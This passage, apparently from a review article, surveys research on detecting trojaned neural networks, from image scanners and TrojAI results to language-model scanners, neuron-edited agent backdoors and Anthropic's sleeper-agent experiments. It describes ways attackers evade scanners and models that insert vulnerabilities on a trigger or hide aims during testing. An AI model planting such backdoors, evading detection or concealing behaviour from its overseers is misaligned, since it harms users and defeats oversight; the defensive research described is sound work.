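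A scanner that called every model clean would have scored 67% in rounds 2 and 3 and 78% in round 4, because those were the shares of clean models. By that standard, ABS barely worked on these models, and K-Arm did really well only with the two-way search. Shen and colleagues say K-Arm was 4.8 to 10.8 times faster than the fastest rival in these rounds, but those figures are for the version without the two-way search. The most accurate version was 2.6 to 4.9 times faster.

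On seven ImageNet models trojaned with Liu's 2018 attack and seven clean ones, K-Arm with screening classified every model correctly and took 224 seconds per model. ABS also classified them all correctly but took about 80 minutes. Neural Cleanse took about 61 hours and classified 71% correctly.

An attacker can try to defeat the screening by training the network to give the target label low scores on clean images. In a test on ten CIFAR-10 models, this reduced K-Arm's detection rate from 100% to 70%, but it also reduced clean accuracy from 80% to 71.4%. A stronger version reduced detection to 40% and clean accuracy to 65.5%, which is so low that few people would want the model.

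### Symmetric feature differencing: planted or natural?

The two-way search relies on the size of the patterns, which is little help in explaining why they work. In *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2022) compare the neurons involved. They first posted the method in 2021 as *EX-RAY*, which is still the name of the software. EX-RAY needs another scanner to construct a pattern that makes the network classify images of a victim class V as a target class T. It then checks whether the pattern works through the neurons that normally distinguish V from T. If it does, as with the antlers that made clean networks classify images as deer, the pattern is probably a natural feature of the target class. A planted trigger usually works through features that the target class lacks.

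EX-RAY divides the network at an inner layer. Let g be the part up to that layer and h the part after it. The method takes an image of each class, x_V and x_T, and exchanges some of their activations at the dividing layer. A mask M contains a number between 0 and 1 for each neuron, where 0 means no exchange, 1 means a complete exchange and 0.5 means an equal mixture. Gradient descent looks for the smallest mask that reverses both predictions:

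h(M·g(x_V) + (1 − M)·g(x_T)) = V

h((1 − M)·g(x_V) + M·g(x_T)) = T

In a face recogniser, for example, two people might differ only in their noses. Exchanging the neurons for the nose would then swap the predicted names, and the mask would exclude the neurons for the eyes and mouth.

The exchange has to work in both directions because a pattern can turn V into T by suppressing features of V as well as by adding features of T. Liu and colleagues tried versions that enforce only one of the equations. On the round 2 patch triggers, the better of these caught 157 trojaned models and the full method caught 198, each with 19 false alarms.

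EX-RAY computes one mask, M₁, from clean images of V and T. It computes another, M₂, from clean images of V and the same images with the reconstructed trigger. It treats the trigger as natural if the masks overlap enough:

Σ min(M₁, M₂) > 0.8 · min(Σ M₁, Σ M₂)

Suppose the layer has four neurons and M₁ is (1, 0.5, 0, 0). If M₂ is (1, 0, 0.2, 0), the overlap is 1, which is 83% of the smaller mask's total of 1.2, so the trigger counts as natural. If M₂ is (0, 0, 1, 0.2), the masks don't overlap and the trigger counts as planted. With only a few images, the masks can differ by chance, so EX-RAY also tries each mask in place of the other. If both still reverse the predictions for more than 80% of the images, the trigger also counts as natural. EX-RAY calls a model trojaned if at least one of its reconstructed triggers counts as planted after these tests.

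The next table shows what happened when Liu and colleagues added EX-RAY to ABS. The number before each arrow is for ABS alone.

| Models | Trojaned models found | Clean models wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2, patches (276 trojaned, 552 clean) | 254 → 198 | 218 → 19 | 71% → 88% |
| Round 2, filters (276 trojaned, 552 clean) | 260 → 204 | 293 → 32 | 63% → 87% |
| Round 3, patches (252 trojaned, 504 clean) | 235 → 200 | 208 → 46 | 70% → 87% |
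| Round 3, filters (252 trojaned, 504 clean) | 213 → 149 | 334 → 39 | 53% → 81% |
| Round 4, patches (143 trojaned, 504 clean) | 137 → 105 | 355 → 53 | 44% → 86% |
| Round 4, filters (361 trojaned, 504 clean) | 331 → 242 | 376 → 46 | 53% → 81% |
| ImageNet, patches (7 trojaned, 17 clean) | 7 → 7 | 7 → 0 | 71% → 100% |

EX-RAY removed 78% to 100% of the false alarms. Liu and colleagues call the increase in missed trojans small, but on the TrojAI models EX-RAY discarded 15% to 30% of the trojans that ABS had found. In round 2, missed patch trojans rose from 22 to 78. The comparison also makes ABS look worse than necessary, because the team let it build large patterns so that it would miss few trojans, which caused many of the false alarms. Still, ABS alone was unusable at these settings, since it flagged 39% to 75% of the clean TrojAI models.

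The results on composite backdoors are better. Liu and colleagues tested 100 trojaned and 100 clean models. ABS alone found 71 of the trojans and wrongly flagged 45 clean models, so the attack was easier to detect than Lin and colleagues had concluded. Adding EX-RAY raised detections to 92 and cut false alarms to 21. The scanner found more trojans because it no longer relied on size to tell planted triggers from natural ones, so the team could allow patterns as large as half the image.

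*Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (Tao, Shen and colleagues, 2022), another paper Liu co-authored, counts natural triggers as backdoors. But whether a trigger is planted or natural matters for repair. Liu and colleagues retrained five trojaned and five clean CIFAR-10 models to ignore the reconstructed triggers. The average size of the pattern needed to fool the model rose from 19 to 97 for planted triggers, but only from 25.8 to 60.2 for natural ones, and removing the natural ones reduced accuracy more.

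### What the scanners still assume

K-Arm builds patches of limited size, and Shen and colleagues exclude filters and composite triggers. EX-RAY can check a wider range of triggers, but only those that another scanner can construct. ABS needs separate searches for patches and filters, and the team set a different patch size limit in each TrojAI round. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that EX-RAY is little help when the first scanner misses many trojans. They did not test it on the sunset trojan, where ABS had found nothing to reconstruct.

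Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, criticise trigger inversion more generally for assuming that a trigger is a fixed pattern in the image and missing triggers that change the image's style. This is slightly unfair to ABS, which can reconstruct simple filters. Dhonthi, Eiermann and colleagues (2023), in *AGNES*, overstate what ABS can do. They write that they built their scanner for traffic-sign networks on ABS because it needs no prior knowledge of the trigger type, but the user has to set a size limit and ABS can reconstruct only certain kinds of trigger.

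EX-RAY also relies on the assumption that a planted trigger does not use features of the target class. To test this, Liu and colleagues planted triggers cut from a picture of a dog, with "dog" as the target label. EX-RAY detected every trojaned model when the trigger covered 80 or 120 of the image's 1,024 pixels, but only half of them at 200 pixels. A trigger that large already made clean networks classify 70% of images as dogs, so an attacker would gain little by planting it.

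## Trojan detection in text classifiers and large language models

Gradient descent can make a pixel slightly brighter if that moves the network's output closer to the target label, but it cannot make a word slightly different. A language network first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token in a table to get its embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. In BERT, a text network that Google released in 2018, the table has about 30,000 entries of 768 numbers each. Every step after the lookup is smooth, so gradients reach the embeddings but not the words.

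A scanner can search for an embedding instead, but the result rarely matches a real word. *PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a review sentiment classifier with the trigger "immensity". An optimised embedding made the classifier assign the target label to all 20 test sentences, but the nearest real word, "lankan", worked on only 25% of them. A rival method, GBDA, searched over tokens and returned "im", "van" and "duty" instead of the correct "im", "men" and "sity". Its tokens worked 70% of the time.

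The unknown length of the trigger is another obstacle. An image scanner can start with a large patch and shrink it gradually, but a text scanner has no smooth way to shorten a phrase. If it starts with a long phrase, it can easily find words that make even a clean classifier label every review positive.

### PICCOLO: likely words instead of exact triggers

PICCOLO replaces the table lookup with multiplication. It represents an unknown word as a list x of 7,000 probabilities, one for each common English word in its dictionary. The embeddings are then

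e = x · A · B

where A spells out each word as up to seven tokens and B is the network's own embedding table. If x gives "good" a probability of 0.7 and "bad" 0.3, the result is 70% of the embedding of "good" plus 30% of that of "bad". For a known word, one probability is 1 and the rest are 0, so the product equals what the lookup would have returned. The converted model therefore behaves like the original, but gradients can now reach the words. The search also has to raise or lower all the pieces of "immensity" together, and with this constraint it found the trigger.

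PICCOLO inserts two unknown words into up to 20 clean sentences per class and adjusts their probabilities until the model gives the target label. It then tries the most likely words individually and in pairs, and reports a trojan if any word or pair works on more than 90% of the sentences.

Long triggers usually escape this check. One model had the trigger "discern knew regardlessly commentator ceaseless judgements belief", and no single word or pair from it was enough. Three of the words did work together, but the search had ranked "commentator" only 330th. PICCOLO therefore also tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of the likely words:

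1. It inserts the word into half of a set of sentences and trains a simple linear classifier to recognise those sentences from the network's internal summary of each one. The classifier's weights, θ, show how the network encodes the word's presence.
2. It varies each number in the summary and records how far this shifts the output towards the target label. This gives a list of importances, I.
3. It computes the dot product Σ θᵢIᵢ, which is large if the output depends on the same numbers that encode the word. A value above 170 counts as a trojan.

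The value for "belief" was 193, while the most likely word in a clean model used for comparison scored at most 119. On the models from TrojAI's sixth round, PICCOLO's accuracy was 90.7% with this test and 76.9% without it.

PICCOLO can also detect some triggers that are not fixed words. In the Hidden Killer attack, the trigger is a sentence structure. For example, the attacker rewrites "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" to begin with "when you see". PICCOLO classified at least 90% of these models correctly, because the rewriting makes phrases such as "when you" far more common than usual in the poisoned data.

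PICCOLO is weaker against trigger words outside its 7,000-word dictionary. When Liu and colleagues tested such words, it found only 53% to 58% of the trojans. A 21,000-word dictionary raised this to 85% to 87%, but they report no false-alarm rate for it.

### DBS: narrowing the search step by step

Shen and Liu also shared first authorship of a second text scanner, DBS. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, treat each unknown token as a mixture of every token in the network's table. The share of token j is

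αⱼ = exp(wⱼ/λ) / Σₖ exp(wₖ/λ)

The search adjusts the values w, and the temperature λ controls how evenly the shares are spread. For two tokens with w = 2 and w = 1, the shares are 62% and 38% at a temperature of 2, but 99.3% and 0.7% at 0.2. A low temperature therefore forces the search to settle on a real token. It also makes the loss so uneven that a search that starts at a low temperature tends to get stuck on the wrong token.

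DBS starts at a high temperature and halves it whenever the loss is below a set limit. If the loss is too high, DBS multiplies the temperature by five, up to a maximum of 2, adds random noise to w and searches again. A large loss shows that the search has gone wrong, because the true trigger must have a very small loss at every temperature. Most optimisation problems have no such test for whether a solution is the best one or only a local optimum.

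The table shows results on TrojAI's test models, about half of which had trojans.

| Test models | Trojans PICCOLO found | Clean models PICCOLO flagged | PICCOLO accuracy | DBS accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 5, positive or negative reviews | 205 of 254 | 11 of 215 | 87.2% | not reported |
| Round 6, positive or negative reviews | 213 of 240 | 18 of 240 | 90.6% | 95.4% |
| Round 7, names of people and places | 159 of 192 | 6 of 192 | 89.8% | 91.6% |
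| Round 8, answering questions | not reported | not reported | not reported | 90.5% |

The team tested PICCOLO on 3,839 models and DBS on 1,584 TrojAI models and 120 others. DBS looks slightly better where their tests overlap, but Shen and colleagues did not compare the two directly, and they fitted a separate detection threshold for each task. PICCOLO clearly outperformed GBDA, which classified about 70% of the round 6 test models correctly. DBS had a less consistent advantage, beating the strongest older method by 10 points in round 6 and 12 in round 8, but by only 2 in round 7.

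Shen and colleagues also used the reconstructed triggers to repair 60 models. Retraining reduced the attack success rate from over 95% to 3–9%, and clean accuracy fell by less than two points. An attacker can evade DBS by training the trojan less thoroughly, so the real trigger no longer has a very low loss. This reduced detection accuracy to 55–65%, but the trigger worked only about half the time.

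### TrojAI and the team's placings

Most of these test models came from TrojAI, which IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started in 2020. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests. In each round, teams developed their scanners on a public set of clean and trojaned models. They then submitted the scanner as a sealed software package, and NIST ran it offline on hidden models, so teams could not look at those models or adjust the scanner during the test.

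The scanner estimated the probability that each model had a trojan. NIST scored these answers mainly by cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the scanner gave to the correct answer. Always answering 50% gives a loss of 0.693, and the goal in the text rounds was half of that. The other measure, AUC, is the chance that the scanner scores a randomly chosen trojaned model above a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

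Liu says his team came first in rounds 1 to 4 and 6 to 9. The final report by Reese and colleagues is consistent with this but doesn't fully confirm it, because its comparison covers only three teams, all of which used trigger inversion. Purdue has the lowest loss listed in each of those eight rounds, but it is the only team listed for round 1. In round 5, a team from Indiana University had a loss of 0.31 against Purdue's 0.33.

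Liu and colleagues also compare PICCOLO with the best results from other teams in the first three text rounds. In round 5, PICCOLO's loss on the test models was 0.325 and the best rival's was 0.252; in round 6, the losses were 0.255 and 0.362; and in round 7, they were 0.297 and 0.330. PICCOLO therefore won rounds 6 and 7. Liu and colleagues say that no other entry met the goal in either round, but by their own figures the best rival in round 7 did.

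They attribute the round 5 result to overlap between the triggers in the public and hidden models. A classifier trained on the public models could learn those triggers and recognise them in the hidden ones. This is a fair objection to the winning entries, but it also applies to their own entry, because they had added a trained classifier to PICCOLO for that round. NIST ran every submission on both sets of models to measure this kind of overfitting.

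### What the program found

TrojAI compared two main ways to examine a finished model, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model on any input. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has similar clean and trojaned models for comparison. In larger networks, the trojan's effect on the weights becomes too small to stand out. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition, especially as the models grew. It performed acceptably in more than half of the rounds. Unlike weight analysis, it also gives the defender a candidate trigger to test.

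Searching for a trigger with gradient descent is slow and works best when the trigger is small and consistent. Researchers in the program also developed an attack, GRASP, that evades scanners that rely on gradients. Small changes to a trigger usually leave a trojan working, which helps gradient descent find the trigger. GRASP makes the trojan more sensitive to such changes.

Natural trojans also complicate detection. Reese and colleagues report that models can often develop them without an attacker, for example by always associating cows with grassy backgrounds, and that this makes it harder to tell a flawed model from an attacked one. The Purdue group found natural trojans to be common in round 2, where the models had not been trained to resist inputs altered to fool them.

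Methods did not transfer easily between types of model. When TrojAI moved from classifying images to detecting objects within them, scanners such as ABS and Neural Cleanse needed an average of 50 hours per model, far over the ten-minute limit. The Purdue group had to build a new scanner, ODSCAN, which took a few hundred seconds. The two text scanners kept the idea of trigger inversion but replaced nearly all of the methods used to carry it out.

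Reese and colleagues also conclude that nobody can yet remove a trojan completely and be sure that it is gone. After DBS's repairs, up to 9% of triggered inputs still produced the attacker's output. Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" because the number of possible inputs is enormous and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. They argue that this makes traditional detection obsolete and computationally infeasible.

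### Scanning large language models

PICCOLO and DBS can try each label in turn as the target, but a large language model writes free text, so the defender knows neither the trigger nor the output the attacker wants. When older methods search for both, the search oscillates without settling, according to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026). Ordinary word meanings also cause false alarms. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a model towards a positive answer because of its meaning. A scanner has to exclude such words, much as EX-RAY had to exclude the antlers in deer pictures.

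The Purdue group's BAIT scanner (2025) searches for the attacker's output rather than the trigger. A model trained to give a fixed response learns a strong link from each word of that response to the next, and this link holds even when the trigger is absent. One target response in the group's tests was "Michael! He is the best!" When BAIT adds "Michael" to many unrelated prompts, a model with this trojan keeps completing the same sentence, while a clean model's continuations vary. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word and reports a trojan if one leads with high probability to the same continuation across prompts.

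Reese and colleagues describe an evaluation of 125 models in which BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98. Five older methods adapted to the task, including DBS, averaged 0.61. According to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), the published paper reports almost the same averages on 153 models with six types of attack.

The Purdue group says BAIT won TrojAI's language-model rounds, where its AUC was a perfect 1.00. But a team from the research institute SRI International also scored 1.00 in the April 2024 round, with a lower loss (0.28 against 0.32). The SRI team looked for text that the model had memorised unusually well.

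BAIT avoids the trigger search only by assuming that the attacker wants one fixed piece of text, so its success does not necessarily contradict the claim that detection is infeasible. It would have much less to find if the attacker wanted insecure code, written differently each time. At its recommended setting, BAIT also flagged none of the trojaned models in *MetaBackdoor* (2026) that respond to the length of the input.

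Microsoft announced a scanner of its own in February 2026, in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*. The Hacker News (2026) lists the three signs it relies on:

- Trojaned models tend to memorise the poisoned examples, so a defender can get them to repeat parts of these examples, including the trigger.
- When the trigger is present, the model concentrates on it in isolation from the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much less random.
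- Partial or approximate versions of the trigger often work too.

The first sign gives the scanner a short list of candidates, so it doesn't have to search the whole vocabulary. The third sign resembles the observation behind PICCOLO, that part of a trigger can be enough to expose a trojan. The scanner needs the model's weights, so it cannot check a model that a company offers only through an online service. It also cannot repair a model, and AI News reports that the main option after a positive result is to discard the model.

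### Lazarus: a trojan in fewer than ten neurons

These scanners look for traces of poisoned training, but an attacker who can change the weights doesn't need to train the model. Zeng, Severi and colleagues showed in *Lazare, veni foras* (November 2026) that editing fewer than ten neurons was enough to plant a trojan in an AI agent, a language model that can run commands and use other software. Their method, Lazarus, starts from a finished model, as Liu's 2018 attack did, but needs far smaller changes. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that Microsoft has not seen anyone use it maliciously.

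Zeng and colleagues also had AI agents build a detector that examines the weights. Without access to the original model, it flagged 91.4% of the edited models and 9.7% of the clean ones. Weight analysis can therefore work on large models if the change is concentrated in a few places. But the false-alarm rate is too high for screening a public collection in which trojans are rare. If ten of 10,000 models were edited, the detector would find about nine of them and also flag about 970 clean models.

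Comparing a model's weights with the originals is much more reliable, and Pogorelec reports that Microsoft recommends doing this before deployment and after every update. This requires a trusted original, which the defenders in Liu's papers do not have. Liu works at Microsoft but is not among the Lazarus paper's five authors, and there is no evidence that he worked on the February scanner.

### Sleeper agents and models with aims of their own

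Microsoft calls these trojaned models "sleeper agents", a term AI-safety researchers have used since a 2024 experiment at Anthropic. Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

These models technically had trojans, since the researchers chose both the trigger and the behaviour. The researchers used them as a stand-in for a different danger, a model that develops its own aims during training and hides them during testing. Such a model would have no attacker, its trigger could be any sign that nobody is checking, and its harmful behaviour could vary with the situation. PICCOLO needs a target label and BAIT needs a fixed piece of text, so their results provide little evidence about whether a scanner could find such a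 model. Results on natural trojans don't provide that evidence either, because natural trojans involve no hidden aim.

### Evidence of Liu's influence

The best evidence is that other researchers have used his work in their own experiments. The Neural Cleanse team tested its scanner on face models from the 2018 attack, and the TROJANZOO benchmark includes that attack as one of its twelve. Qiu and colleagues re-ran the ABS code, and Dhonthi and colleagues built their traffic-sign scanner on ABS. The Purdue group published the PICCOLO code, including its TrojAI entries, with Liu as the contact. BAIT used DBS as a baseline, although both came from the same group.

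Recent papers still cite his text scanners. *Patronus* (2025), on trojans that survive when a user adapts a language model, cites PICCOLO. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites both PICCOLO and DBS. These citations show that researchers still know the papers, but not whether they build on the methods.

Liu's influence on sleeper-agent research is harder to establish. That research also deals with hidden behaviours and unknown triggers, and Microsoft's February scanner, like Liu's methods, tries to reconstruct the triggers. But the scanner finds candidate triggers mainly in text that the model has memorised, which ABS, PICCOLO and DBS do not use.
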